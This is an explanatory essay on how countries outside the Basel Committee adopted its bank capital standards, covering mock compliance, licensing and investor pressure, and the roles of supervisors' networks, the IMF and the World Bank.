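Outside Europe, 29 jurisdictions were under Basel III and 29 were still under the 1988 rules. Hohl and colleagues found that 97 of the 100 jurisdictions had changed the capital rules they adopted. Some changes made the rules stricter, and 18 of the 60 Basel III jurisdictions had set their minimum ratios above the committee's.

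Poorer countries started later. *Basel standards and their widespread but selective adoption*, from the Global Economic Governance Programme at Oxford, covers 45 low- and lower-middle-income countries in 2015. Its more detailed count divides the standards into 22 components. Of the 45 countries, 19 had adopted none of these, 21 had adopted between one and nine, and five had adopted between 10 and 13. The group also followed eleven cases closely. When the project began in 2015, only Pakistan, Kenya and Nigeria had adopted anything from Basel II or III. By January 2019, all except Ethiopia had done so.

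Ethiopia followed in November 2025. Addis Fortune's *NBE Updates Banking Supervision with Basel-Aligned Capital Rules* (2025) reports that the National Bank of Ethiopia raised the minimum capital ratio from 8% to 11% and brought in requirements for credit, market and operational risk. Banks have until 31 December 2026 to comply in full.

In the latest regional count, from Latin America and the Caribbean, 13 of the 18 authorities that answered Celis and colleagues required Basel III for at least some institutions. Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, which are members of the committee, were among the 13, so the figure for non-members was 10 of 15. Many of these countries applied different standards to different lenders. Chile, for instance, used Basel III for banks and Basel II for credit unions. The final reforms of 2017 have spread less far. In a 2025 poll of 26 supervisory institutions, described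 in Central Banking's *Supervisors report low adoption of newer global standards*, only 38.5% had them in force. The sample is too small to support strong conclusions about the world as a whole.

### How a bank can report 8% without holding it

All these counts concern rules, and Jones and Zeitz deliberately draw no conclusion about whether banks and supervisors acted on them. That is a serious gap, because outsiders can rarely check the judgments that a capital ratio depends on.

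A bank with loans of 1,000, all weighted at 100%, and 80 of shareholders' capital has a capital ratio of 8%. Suppose borrowers who owe it 50 will repay only 10. If the bank admits the loss of 40, its capital falls to 40, its loans to 960 and its ratio to 4.2%. It can avoid admitting the loss by lending those borrowers the money to pay their interest, so that their loans appear to be in good order. A supervisor who accepts that the loans are good will still see a ratio of 8%.

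A generous definition of capital can have the same effect even after the bank admits the loss. At a tax rate of 35%, the loss of 40 could save the bank 14 in tax on future profits. If the rules let the bank count this expected saving as a "deferred tax asset", its capital rises from 40 to 54. The saving is worth nothing if the bank never makes another profit, which is when depositors would most need the capital. The bank can then issue subordinated debt of 27 to another bank and buy 27 of that bank's debt in return. Basel I let a bank count subordinated debt up to half of its core capital, so if the national supervisor tolerates the swap, counted capital reaches 81.

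| The bank's accounts | Counted capital | Risk-weighted assets | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss hidden | 80 | 1,000 | 8.0% |
| Loss admitted | 40 | 960 | 4.2% |
| With the tax asset of 14 | 54 | 974 | 5.5% |
| With the swapped debt of 27 | 81 | 1,001 | 8.1% |

The bank in the last row has no more real money to absorb losses than the bank in the second. Basel III's stricter definition of capital closed much of this gap, but only for countries that adopted the definition in full. In the survey by Celis and colleagues, 11 of 18 authorities required banks to deduct deferred tax assets from tier 1 capital. El Salvador required none of the five deductions the survey asked about.

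The political economist Andrew Walter uses the term "mock" compliance for cases where a country adopts a standard on paper but leaves behaviour largely unchanged. His 2008 book *Governing finance* examines Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian financial crisis of 1997. All four came under intense pressure to adopt international standards for banking supervision, company governance and disclosure, and Walter found mock compliance in each, to varying degrees. The crisis was so deep that complying in practice would have been very expensive for private firms and politically difficult for governments.

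Family ownership added to the difficulty. Jones and Zeitz, citing Walter, note that powerful families who owned banks in Malaysia and Thailand fought disclosure rules that would have revealed how much the banks lent to connected firms. Banks also have little incentive to classify loans to their owners' companies as bad.

In the earlier *When do governments implement voluntary codes and standards?*, Walter (2004) doubted that international institutions had much interest in exposing how far the region, and developing countries generally, fell short. If Walter was right, an official record of steady adoption is weak evidence that conduct changed.

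Chey's book *International Harmonization of Financial Regulation?* (2014) examines compliance with Basel I in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Banks in all three formally met the 8% capital requirement for most of 1988 to 2003. Japan's compliance was cosmetic throughout, because lenient supervisors let banks' real capital weaken. Japan had helped write the rule, so cosmetic compliance was not limited to non-members. South Korea, a non-member until 2009, also complied cosmetically at first but later complied more effectively.

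In Taiwan, also a non-member, the regulator adopted the accord because it wanted sounder banks, and at first it enforced the rule better than the other two did. From the mid-1990s, domestic politics weakened its capacity to supervise, and compliance became cosmetic there as well. The Taiwanese case suggests that sincere adoption is not enough if the supervisor later loses the means to enforce the rule. The Korean case shows that a country can also move in the opposite direction, adopting a rule on paper and later beginning to enforce it.

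The VoxEU column singles out Pakistan as a poorer country that complied in substance with the later standards. Politicians, regulators and banks there had all become internationally oriented, which the column describes as rare.

### Whether the rules suited poorer countries

Evidence that adoption made banks safer is thin. The Oxford group finds surprisingly little empirical support for the claim that following the Basel Core Principles, the committee's general standard for supervision since 1997, improves financial stability. The Core Principles are much broader than the capital rules, so this doesn't settle whether the capital rules work. But only 15% of the non-members surveyed in 2011 saw Basel II change their banks' capital significantly, so it can hardly have made most of their banks much safer through higher capital. It might still have helped by improving how banks measured their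 risks, which was often a supervisor's main reason for wanting the models.

Critics of the rules worry most about lending. Making Finance Work for Africa's *Banking Supervision and Regulation* warns that stricter capital and liquidity requirements could make bank loans more expensive, harder to get and shorter-term. Basel III's net stable funding ratio, a liquidity rule, requires banks to back long-term loans with stable funding. This is harder in countries with small capital markets, where businesses also depend most on banks for long-term finance. Hohl and colleagues found that only 15 of the 100 jurisdictions they studied had the rule, so most non-members had avoided its possible effects on lending.

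African Business' *Fears that Basel III regulations could penalise Africa* (2026) argues that low credit ratings may force an African bank to hold more capital against its own government's bonds than a European bank holds against French ones. The argument is strongest for foreign-currency bonds, because the Basel rules let national regulators set a lower risk weight for local-currency bonds that a bank has bought with local currency. A lower weight keeps government borrowing cheap, but it also hides the danger that a government in trouble will bring down the banks that lent to it.

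Developing countries bear some of the cost whether or not they adopt the standards. *Global banking rules are failing emerging markets*, a 2025 opinion article by Songwe, Frazer and Henry, argues that international banks must hold too much capital against infrastructure loans to developing economies. They say such loans have performed as well as those in advanced economies, and that a risk weight of 100% often applies even when a development bank shares the risk. If they are right, the damage comes from the rules that members apply to their own banks, so a borrowing country cannot avoid it by keeping Basel I at home.

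The other main objection concerns supervisors' time. Jones and Zeitz argue, with support from the Financial Stability Board, that Basel III relies too heavily on capital ratios for many developing countries and overlooks larger risks, such as banks setting aside too little for bad loans or banking groups not being supervised as a whole. They also cite a World Bank report that found some small or poor countries adopting overly complex rules without thinking through the simpler options. These are officials' judgments rather than measurements of how supervisors spent their time, but the arithmetic of the 8% ratio supports them. In the example above, an examiner who spotted the 50 of troubled loans would have learned far more about the bank than one who refined the weights on the other 950.

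West Africa's regional central bank adopted Basel III and set a capital ratio about 3.5 percentage points above the Basel level, according to Making Finance Work for Africa. But a 2009 study cited by Jones and Zeitz had found that the regional Banking Commission lacked the power to make banks correct violations. Unless the commission has gained that power since, the higher ratio may give depositors little extra protection.

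Defenders of the standards reply that a non-member is free to take only what it can use. Basel II included a simplified method, close to Basel I, for developing countries. Nigeria has adopted only the parts that its supervisors think suit it. Kenya adopted the standard methods of Basel II without the models, and wrote simpler liquidity rules than those of Basel III. Kenya's liquidity rules are arguably better suited to its banks, according to a VoxEU column. In the World Bank and Basel Committee survey, more than 80% of respondents applied adapted rules to at least part of their financial system. They said this promoted stability and made better use of scarce supervisors, though they were judging their own work.

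Adapting the standards is also difficult. Regulators have to decide which banks are simple enough for the simple rules, and stop the others from rearranging their business to qualify. They also worry that foreigners will mistake a tailored rule for a lax one. A country can also choose a bad combination of rules. In 2018, 40 of the Basel III countries let banks use their own models. Of these, 24 limited how far the models could reduce capital requirements, another six had the leverage ratio as a safeguard, and ten had neither.

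Ethiopia now has to make these choices. In allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Banking Sector Transition to Basel II and III*, the Addis Ababa lawyer Hassen Mama Muse argues that the new directive imposes a sophisticated foreign model on banks that have only begun to automate their records. The directive recognises ratings from Standard and Poor's, Moody's and Fitch, but very few Ethiopian companies have one. Muse fears that banks will buy government bonds instead of lending to unrated businesses. A risk weight of 100% on those businesses would be no higher than under Basel I, but the minimum capital ratio is rising. A loan of 100 that required 8 of capital will now require 11, and would require 16.5 at a weight of 150%.

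Despite these objections, Muse does not ask the National Bank to abandon the directive. The commentary recommends adding a simple leverage ratio, inspecting banks closely instead of relying on their reports, and adjusting the weights for sectors such as agriculture where Ethiopian data justify it.

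## Market access and investors as reasons to adopt

Jones (2020), in *Regulatory interdependence in global finance*, finds that regulators in poorer countries seldom adopted the standards mainly to make their own banks safer. The study draws on more than two hundred interviews for the eleven cases that the Oxford group followed. Much of the pressure to adopt came from abroad. Banks wanted licences in foreign financial centres, and both banks and governments wanted foreign money.

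### How a licence application leads to a new rule at home

Suppose a Taiwanese bank wants to open a branch in New York. The American authorities cannot judge the branch separately from the head office in Taipei, so they need to know whether the Taiwanese regulator oversees the whole bank and makes it hold enough capital. They could study Taiwan's laws, accounts and inspection methods, but it is much easier to ask whether Taiwan applies the Basel standards, which they already know well. The Taiwanese regulator can anticipate this question and improve its banks' chances by adopting the standards before the banks apply.

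The committee's 1983 guidelines had already given host supervisors agreed grounds for turning banks away. In the United States these grounds became law after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). BCCI's holding company and one of its main banking subsidiaries were chartered in Luxembourg but did no banking there, and the group ran most of its business from London. In May 1991 William Taylor, who had negotiated the capital agreement with the British four years earlier, testified that Luxembourg's authorities therefore did not supervise the group as a whole. *The Regulators*, part of a US Senate report on the affair, treats this structure as a deliberate way to avoid regulation. BCCI had also secretly gained control of American banks through nominees.

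Congress responded in December 1991 with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act. *The Foreign Bank Supervision Act of 1991*, by Gail, Norton and O'Neal, also links the act to the questionable American activities of an Italian bank, Banca Nazionale del Lavoro. Before the act, a foreign bank could open a branch with a licence from a single American state, without federal approval.

Under the new law, which is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, a foreign bank needs the Federal Reserve's approval to open a U.S. branch. The Federal Reserve can approve the branch only if the bank's home authorities subject it to "comprehensive supervision or regulation on a consolidated basis", which BCCI's did not. The bank must also give the Federal Reserve the information it needs to assess the application. The current text makes an exception for banks whose home authorities are actively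 working to establish consolidated supervision. The Federal Reserve can also close an existing state-licensed branch if the home authorities neither meet the test nor make demonstrable progress towards it. A country can therefore help its banks just by starting reforms, and if it refuses, they may lose branches they already have.

The licensing test does not mention Basel, but later in the same section Congress told the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to analyse the Basel capital framework and write guidelines for converting foreign banks' capital into American equivalents. When Banco do Brasil wanted to buy an American bank, the Federal Reserve (2012) noted that the Brazilian bank's capital exceeded the Basel minimum and accepted it as equivalent to what American rules would require.

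EU member states may restrict non-EU banks if their home country's rules fall short of EU standards, according to *Financial convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019). The EU had based its own capital rules on the Basel guidelines, so this test in effect compared foreign rules with Basel. Jones and Zeitz report that American and European regulators commonly judged foreign supervision by the Basel Core Principles in the 2000s, and by Basel II from 2007, though neither made adopting these standards an explicit condition of entry. Both have relied on Basel standards less in these judgments since the financial crisis, because each distrusts the other's changes to Basel III.

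In its first years the American law delayed many banks but formally refused few, if any. *Foreign Banks* (1996), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, counts 96 applications up to January 1996. The Federal Reserve had approved 45, was considering 28, and had returned six, mostly because the applications lacked information. Banks had withdrawn the other 17. The report lists no refusals, but a bank that expects one can withdraw first, and supervision was among the reasons for withdrawal.

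Delay hurt even the banks that were eventually approved. Their applications for offices took 574 days on average before the Federal Reserve simplified its procedure in March 1993, and 293 days afterwards. Its staff blamed the delays partly on applicants who did not understand how much detail it wanted about their home supervision. Banks probably waited less if their home regulator could point to a standard the Federal Reserve already knew.

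The Federal Reserve was less strict about representative offices, which look for customers but cannot take deposits or make loans. It approved 18 of them, sometimes without deciding whether supervision in the bank's home country was adequate. But in the most serious case between 1993 and 1995, it joined other supervisors in ordering Daiwa Bank to end its American operations. Daiwa's home country, Japan, was a founding member of the Basel Committee.

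### Why banks prefer branches to subsidiaries

A host country that distrusts a bank's home supervisor could require the bank to set up a subsidiary, with its own capital under the host's rules. Banks often prefer branches. Foreign banks had $974 billion of American assets at the end of 1995, according to GAO. They held $761 billion in branches and agencies (offices much like branches that generally cannot take deposits) and $208 billion in subsidiaries.

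One reason is that a parent bank cannot simply use a subsidiary's surplus capital to support loans elsewhere. A branch has no capital of its own and relies on that of the whole bank.

The choice between a branch and a subsidiary also affects the size of the loans a bank can make. Under *12 USC 3102* of the U.S. Code, a federally licensed branch's capital-based limits are calculated from the capital of its foreign parent. If the law capped loans to any one borrower at 15% of capital, a bank with capital of 1,000 that put 50 into a subsidiary could lend a single customer only 7.5 through the subsidiary, but 150 through a branch. A bank that lends to large companies has good reason to want a branch. A bank that wants ordinary American savers as customers may still need a subsidiary, because the 1991 act barred branches from obtaining deposit insurance.

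The arrangement suits the bank, but it makes the host country depend on the bank's home supervisor. If a branch lends badly, the capital that should absorb the loss is in another country, where the home supervisor oversees it.

### What investors and rating agencies look for

Banks also have to satisfy the investors who lend to them or buy their shares. These investors cannot inspect every loan, and a bank's own claim to be sound tells them little. If the bank's country applies an international standard, they at least have a simple measure to compare across borders. This puts pressure on other countries to adopt the standard. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001) quotes Bernard Fraser, the governor of Australia's central bank, who said in 1995 that once the G10 central banks had adopted capital requirements, banks in countries that did not follow risked "being perceived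 as somewhat inferior institutions".

Capital rules did not simply fall to the level of the laxest country, because lenders may charge more to a bank with little capital, and other banks may be reluctant to deal with it. Such a bank can lend more cheaply, and American bankers complained in the 1980s that Japanese banks did so. But Simmons argues that most banks cannot safely ignore their reputation and compete on price alone. She also does not expect standards to rise forever, because at some point extra capital costs a bank more than the added safety is worth.

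Rating agencies can make the pressure explicit. In a 2018 comment quoted by Jones and Zeitz, Fitch said Colombia's banks "trail international peers that use more conservative and globally accepted capital standards" because the country had not fully aligned its rules with Basel III. An executive director of India's central bank argued similarly in 2015 that any deviation from global standards "will hurt us both by way of reputation and ...". India had by then been a member of the Basel Committee for six years, so his remark better explains why a member kept to the rules than why an outsider would adopt them.

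Governments competing for the same investors also watch each other. Discussing Ghana's move to Basel II, a leading Ghanaian banker pointed out that Nigeria and other African markets were changing their laws to follow international norms, and said Ghana must not be "left behind in our bid to attract and retain capital". By this reasoning, each country that adopts the standards gives its competitors another reason to adopt them, whether or not the rules suit their banks.

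Iran is an extreme case. In January 2016, three days after economic sanctions were lifted, its central bank governor promised to move quickly to the latest Basel standards. Jones explains that the governor wanted to reassure foreign companies and help Iranian banks borrow abroad and process international payments again.

All these people were describing what they thought investors wanted. Their statements are good evidence of motive, but they do not show that adoption lowered any bank's borrowing costs. Investors can also check a country's rules much more easily than they can tell whether a bank has renewed a bad loan to hide a loss, so they may reward mock compliance as well as real compliance. But Jones and Zeitz note that financial centres that depend on secrecy may deliberately reject international standards to show customers that they will stay discreet.

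### Foreign banks as carriers of the standards

A bank with subsidiaries in several countries has to report under several sets of rules, so it should prefer a single rulebook. Large South-East Asian banks have publicly urged other regulators in the region to follow Malaysia in applying the Basel standards, and Nigerian banks have pressed for stricter rules in the West African countries where they operate. Supervisors can also want common rules. Vietnam's supervisors were keen to adopt Basel II as the country opened to foreign banks, because the standard would give them a "common language" with those banks' home supervisors.

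Jones and Zeitz compare Colombia and Madagascar, which each had six foreign-owned banks in 2008. The parent banks in Colombia's case were from Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States, where regulators had adopted much of the standards. Those in Madagascar's case were from France, Mauritius and Mali. Colombia had adopted six of Basel II's ten components and Madagascar one. This is consistent with foreign banks bringing their home rules with them, but Colombia is also far richer, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate the effect of wealth from that of foreign banks.

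Foreign banks might also gain an advantage over weaker local rivals, especially where Basel II lets them use their own models. Suppose a foreign bank's model gives a safe company a risk weight of 40%, while a local bank without a model has to use 100%. For a loan of 100, the foreign bank needs 3.2 of capital and the local bank needs 8, so the foreign bank can offer a lower interest rate. GlobalCapital's *Bank accords debate* reported a forecast of this kind for Asia, with HSBC and Standard Chartered among the likely winners and the greatest strain on capital expected at banks in Indonesia, the Philippines and India.

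The advantage depends on local regulators allowing the models, and most non-members did not. In the Oxford group's eleven cases, foreign banks generally did not lobby for the standards, although Jones had expected them to. They adapted their business to local conditions and took much the same view of regulation as domestic banks. The examples from South-East Asia and West Africa show that some banks do press for common rules, but the case that foreign banks generally drive adoption is weaker than the case for licences or investors.

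### When markets spread a rule

Simmons offers a theory of why some financial rules spread through markets and others only under pressure. She starts from the dominance of American finance, with Britain second. The United States makes a rule for its own reasons and can keep it whatever other countries do. Whether and how the rule then spreads depends on whether other countries have an incentive to copy it, and whether the United States suffers if they do not.

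| | Failure to copy harms the dominant centre | Failure to copy does little harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Others gain by copying** | Markets spread the rule, and an international body offers information and training. Example: bank capital | Markets spread the rule with little central organisation. Example: accounting rules for companies selling shares |
| **Others gain by not copying** | The centre applies political pressure, often through an international body. Example: money laundering | The centre makes little effort, and the rule is unlikely to spread |

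Simmons places capital standards in the top left of the table. A weak foreign bank can harm American banks because banks lend so much to one another. Between 1983 and 1997, claims on other banks made up about 58% of the assets of banks in countries that reported to the BIS. Other countries also had reason to copy the rule, because a sound reputation brought their banks business. The United States could therefore rely mostly on markets to spread the rule, while the BIS ran meetings and training courses. By 1994, 92% of the 129 countries in a BIS survey reported a risk-weighted approach like Basel's, though Simmons allows that such figures may be exaggerated.

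Countries that refuse to adopt strict rules against money laundering attract customers, because criminals look for banks that ask no questions. Each country that tightens its rules leaves more of this business to the rest. Bankers in Liechtenstein said that even mild rules on reporting suspicious activity threatened the country's competitiveness. In 1988 Congress gave the president power to cut foreign banks off from the American clearing system if they would not agree to record large cash deposits. This achieved little, partly because the Treasury opposed it and officials feared retaliation. In 1989 the rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force, which inspects its members' laws and urges banks to avoid uncooperative countries. Even so, Simmons found in 2001 that agreement was far from complete.

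Accounting rules spread because companies wanted to sell shares in New York, and American regulators required them to report under American rules. Daimler-Benz reported a profit of 615 million marks for 1993 under German rules and a loss of 1.8 billion under American ones. Other German companies followed it to reach American investors. The United States had little to lose if foreign companies stayed away, so it did not need to pressure their governments.

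The theory explains well why money laundering standards required pressure and capital standards required much less. But Simmons chose her cases to illustrate the combinations in the table, so they do not test the theory independently. She also plays down bargaining, saying that negotiations after the dominant centre has acted are "merely splitting hairs". That description fits small countries better than Japan, which won a concession on its banks' hidden gains.

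### Fear of exclusion in South Korea and Taiwan

Simmons counts access to the dominant centre's markets as a market incentive, although officials decide who gets a licence. In *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, a study of how South Korea and Taiwan responded to Basel I, Chey (2007) concludes that regulators in both countries adopted the accord mainly because they feared that other governments might close their markets to banks that did not comply. In this account, investors were less important.

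Taiwan had a lot to lose if foreign regulators refused its banks licences. Its banks had 80 overseas offices in 1995, 44 of them branches, according to Chen (2015). Taiwan also accounted for seven of the 45 applications that the Federal Reserve had approved by January 1996, more than any other country. Taiwan had adopted the accord before then, so these figures cannot prove why it adopted, but they show that its banks cared about foreign licences.

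The fear of exclusion did much less to make banks comply in substance. *Compliance with international regulatory regimes* (Chey 2006), a thesis that also covers Japan, finds that pressure from markets and from abroad helped bring about formal compliance in all three countries. Neither was enough to secure real compliance, which required a national regulator with enough independence and the capacity to deal with banks that fell short. Real compliance also depended on who at home would bear the cost.

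Taiwanese banks kept expanding abroad after enforcement at home weakened in the mid-1990s, and had 293 overseas offices by the end of 2013. Host countries and foreign investors either did not notice the change or did not think it serious enough to stop the banks. Walter also found that market pressure for real compliance was often weak in East Asia after the 1997 crisis.

### Banks with no plans abroad

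A bank that takes deposits and lends only at home doesn't need a New York licence. If it also raises no money abroad, it has little reason to care what Fitch thinks of its country's rules. But it still has to pay for new reporting systems and staff when its regulator adopts the Basel standards. Jones expects such banks to oppose the more complex standards, with the smallest and weakest objecting most. Politicians who use banks to direct credit to chosen industries or to their allies also have reason to resist, because the Basel framework treats such lending as an obstacle to good supervision.

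One large bank with foreign ambitions may influence a country's decision to adopt the standards more than many small banks do. Jones and Zeitz (2017) expected more adoption where a few politically powerful international banks hold most of the banking assets. But in poorer countries, banks rarely dominate the politics of regulation. Some governments there want to turn their capitals into financial centres like Singapore or Mauritius, and Jones finds that they promote the latest standards to attract foreign investors, even if most local banks have never operated abroad.

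## Supervisors' networks, the IMF and the World Bank as reasons to adopt

The West African Economic and Monetary Union, a group of eight mostly French-speaking countries with a common central bank, adopted Basel II and Basel III together in 2016. Illy and Ouedraogo, in *WAEMU*, call the reform unexpected because the union's financial sector is weakly developed and has few links to the international system. National governments and domestic banks took no active part. The regional central bank championed the standards under the influence of regulators in other countries and of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble.

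### Where supervisors meet

Most regions have a group of banking supervisors, and supervisors of offshore centres and of Islamic banks have their own groups. In one regional forum, officials from Australia, China and Indonesia, which have had seats on the Basel Committee since 2009, meet officials from Malaysia, the Philippines and New Zealand, which have none. Jones and Zeitz examined the agendas and records of such meetings and found that officials use them to share experience of implementing the Basel standards. The working group of East Asian and Pacific central banks also meets the committee regularly to discuss implementation.

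Some meetings give outsiders an early view of new rules. In September 2023 the committee held a workshop in Kuala Lumpur on revisions to its Core Principles with SEACEN, a research and training centre run by South-East Asian central banks (SEACEN, 2023). It published the final text seven months later. Bankers sometimes attend such meetings too. A discussion of Basel II in the same city in August 2005 drew about 70 people, including regulators, a representative of the committee, academics, and private bankers from Asia, Europe and Latin America, according to ABAC's *Public/Private Dialogue for the Asia Pacific Region on Cross-Border Implementation of Basel* (2005).

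The Financial Stability Institute, which the BIS created in 1998, trains supervisors in the standards. Its *2025 in review* lists 34 events that year, with 2,937 participants from 169 jurisdictions. Fifteen of the events were meetings for senior officials on implementing policy, and eight were for heads of authorities. The institute's online tutorials had subscribers at 288 authorities in 155 jurisdictions. It and the IMF also jointly ran courses on bank supervision and on handling failed banks.

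These figures count the officials the institute reaches but don't measure whether it changes what they do. Still, a supervisor who learned to measure capital from Basel course material will probably start from the Basel standards when drafting a national rule.

### Learning, emulation and protection against blame

Officials who meet regularly may copy each other because they have learned that a policy works. Learning, in the strict sense, means using evidence from other countries to move from a less effective policy to a more effective one, but that evidence is often missing. Jones (2014), in *Global Banking Standards and Low Income Countries*, names only one Core Principle that studies had linked to stronger banks, the one on banks' reporting of their financial data. A regulator can still learn from a neighbour how to introduce a Basel rule, for example how long banks need to prepare, without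 learning whether the rule is worth having.

Regulators who emulate others need no such evidence. They copy the policies of colleagues they see as leaders in their field because they want to belong among them. According to VoxEU, regulators in developing countries often call Basel II and III "the gold standard" even while acknowledging the standards' shortcomings. Such remarks are hard to explain as learning. A regulator whose group has committed itself to a standard also risks colleagues' disapproval by not introducing it.

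A regulator may also adopt a standard as protection against blame. Suppose a large bank fails in a country that wrote its own capital rule. Legislators will ask why the country departed from a rule that a hundred others use, and the regulator will have to defend every choice. A regulator who had copied Basel could reply that the rule was international best practice. Depositors may lose just as much in either case, but the second regulator's career is at less risk. If a country's own rule prevents a crisis, hardly anyone will notice, so the regulator has little reward for taking the risk of writing one.

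These motives are hard to tell apart from outside because they all lead regulators to have the same rules as their neighbours. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 offers a partial test. It discredited banks' own risk models, and the number of non-members that allowed these models did not grow after 2010. Regulators may have learned from the crisis, but the shortage of staff able to check the models would explain this equally well. The same motives can also slow adoption, since a regulator whose neighbours all keep Basel I has little to fear from keeping it too.

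### Outsiders without seats

The Basel Committee began to involve other countries in its drafting more than a decade before it gave them seats. Its members had found their 1992 minimum standards hard to apply, partly because bank secrecy laws kept home supervisors from seeing what their banks did abroad. At the end of 1994 they formed a working group with the Offshore Group of Banking Supervisors, whose 19 members included the Cayman Islands, Jersey, Panama and Singapore.

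The result was the Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996), whose 29 recommendations gave something to both home and host supervisors. Under these recommendations, home supervisors could inspect their banks' offices abroad. They could also see depositors' names if they suspected serious crime, the host supervisor consented and local law allowed it. Host supervisors could stop an inspection if they had reason to believe it was not for supervision, and could withhold information from anyone they had good cause to think would misuse it.

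In June 1996 supervisors from 140 countries discussed the report in Stockholm, at a conference held every two years since 1979. They endorsed its principles and agreed to work towards applying them. More than a hundred of these countries belonged to neither of the groups that wrote the report.

Regional groups were to continue the discussions in their own regions. The report suggested that they use a checklist to certify which of their members met the standards, and the committee's secretariat was to keep a list of people, such as retired supervisors, who could help check the facts. The working group also warned that authorities without satisfactory evidence about a country would at some stage restrict that country's banks, or their own banks' business there.

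The committee's chairman, Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, told the conference he was gratified that so many countries had voluntarily followed the committee's standards, but said this gave the committee an additional responsibility. According to the Basel Committee's *Ninth International Conference of Banking Supervisors* (1996), he thought it might need a more structured way to cooperate with supervisors outside the G10. The Independent reported in 1996 that the BIS had also decided to admit nine more central banks, including those of Brazil, China, India and Mexico, though this did not give them seats on the committee.

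The demand for a broader standard came from governments and the IMF. After Mexico's financial crisis of 1994–95, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, called for international safeguards against financial risk. In 1996 they urged better bank regulation, particularly in emerging economies. That year, IMF research found that 133 of the fund's 181 member countries had had banking problems in the previous fifteen years. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (1997) explains that IMF staff needed a general statement of what sound supervision involved so they could look for weaknesses when reviewing a country's economy.

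The committee responded with 25 Core Principles, published in September 1997. Officials from Chile, China, the Czech Republic, Hong Kong, Mexico, Russia and Thailand were in the drafting group, and nine other non-members were closely associated with the work. The principles cover all of a supervisor's job. For example, they require supervisors to be independent, to be able to refuse or revoke a bank's licence, and to check banks' reports through inspections or outside auditors.

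Principle 6 of the Basel Committee's *Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision, final version* (1997) requires capital minimums for all banks. These must be no lower than those of Basel I, the 1988 accord, "at least for internationally active banks". A country that accepted the principles therefore also accepted the Basel I minimum of 8% for those banks. Non-members of the Committee helped draft the principles, but they could not influence the 8% figure, which had been set nine years earlier.

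The committee invited supervisors everywhere to endorse the principles by October 1998. Those who did promised to review their own arrangements and to start correcting any serious shortcomings as quickly as their legal powers allowed. Australia, then a non-member, found that it complied with almost all of the principles. One doubtful case was that it let foreign-owned merchant banks do banking business without a banking licence. The Reserve Bank had recommended ending this, but the government refused because it feared that doing so would reduce competition.

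### Who assesses a country, and what a poor grade leads to

The Basel Committee had suggested that the IMF and the World Bank, which lends to developing countries, use the principles in their work with governments. Early assessments showed that people interpreted the principles in "widely diverging ways", so in October 1998 the committee decided to produce a common assessment method, which representatives of both institutions helped draft. In 1999 the IMF and the World Bank started the Financial Sector Assessment Program, in which they examine a country's financial system and can grade its supervisors against the principles.

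A country usually assesses itself first. The Basel Committee's *Core Principles Methodology* (2006) calls for qualified outsiders with practical experience to supplement this self-assessment, and for legal and accounting expertise. The assessors are IMF and World Bank staff and outside experts, many of them current or former supervisors. They rate the country as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant with each principle.

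The assessors grade the supervisory system rather than individual banks. To judge the principle on capital, for example, they would read the law and then ask what the supervisor did when a bank fell below the minimum. If the supervisor had let the bank carry on, a good law should not earn the top grade. The assessments can therefore detect some of the mock compliance that surveys of published rules miss. But assessors visit only briefly and depend on what officials show them, so they may not discover that a bank has been renewing bad loans to hide its losses.

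A poor grade carries no penalty in itself. The assessors recommend changes, and the government decides whether to make them. The detailed grades are normally published only with the government's consent. If they are published, investors can read them, and so can foreign supervisors deciding whether to license the country's banks.

Belize adopted several recommendations from its 2011 assessment. The IMF's *Belize* (2014) reports that the central bank tightened its rules on classifying loans and setting money aside for losses. Banks now had to give more weight to whether a borrower could repay and less to the value of the collateral.

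West Africa went much longer between assessments, from 2008 to 2022. In the IMF's *West African Economic and Monetary Union* (2022), a joint IMF and World Bank team found that the regional central bank had carried out a comprehensive reform over five years and brought its rules into line with international standards. A 2009 study had found the regional Banking Commission unable to make banks correct violations, and the IMF reports that a reform in 2010 strengthened the commission's enforcement powers. The commission should therefore be better able to enforce its new capital ratio. However, the reform's timing alone does not prove that the 2008 assessment caused it.

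The IMF has more leverage when a government needs a loan. It pays out most loans in stages and can withhold the next instalment until the government has, for example, passed a new banking law. In 1997, the Reserve Bank of Australia expected that assistance programmes would increasingly require countries to bring their supervision up to international standards.

Such conditions have often had less effect than their wording suggests. Jones and Zeitz cite several studies in which borrowers avoided or delayed what they had promised. Walter found mock compliance in Indonesia, South Korea and Thailand, which borrowed from the IMF in the Asian crisis, and also in Malaysia, which did not. The IMF can easily check whether a parliament has passed a law, but it is much harder to check whether a supervisor will enforce that law against a well-connected bank after the last loan instalment.

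### Different advice on Basel II

The IMF and the World Bank routinely recommended Basel I and the Core Principles to all countries. They were more cautious about Basel II and III, and advised poor countries to move gradually and adapt the rules to their own banks.

Belize followed this cautious advice. It said in a survey response, printed in the Financial Stability Institute's *Basel II, 2.5 and III Implementation* (2015), that it was not introducing Basel II or III because the IMF had called them unnecessary for a country whose banks did only traditional business. This is Belize's own summary of the advice, and it suited a regulator with little reason to want a more complicated rule. But Belize instead introduced stricter loan rules, which addressed the more basic danger that banks would fail to recognise their bad loans.

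In 2003 the Central African Banking Commission planned to introduce Basel II, but the IMF persuaded it to wait until 2015. In francophone West Africa, the IMF strongly advocated the move to Basel II. Timing may explain part of the difference, since West Africa adopted the standards only in 2016, a year after the date set for Central Africa. The attitude of the regional central bank probably mattered too, because officials in West Africa already wanted the standards when the IMF encouraged them. Differences between the banking systems cannot easily explain the IMF's advice, because both systems were weakly developed.

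### Drezner's argument about great powers

The political scientist Daniel Drezner gives much less weight to supervisors' networks. In his view, international standards spread when the great powers agree on them, because other states cannot do without access to the largest markets. The great powers can write a rule in a small club and then use bodies with a wider membership, such as the IMF, to press it on everyone else.

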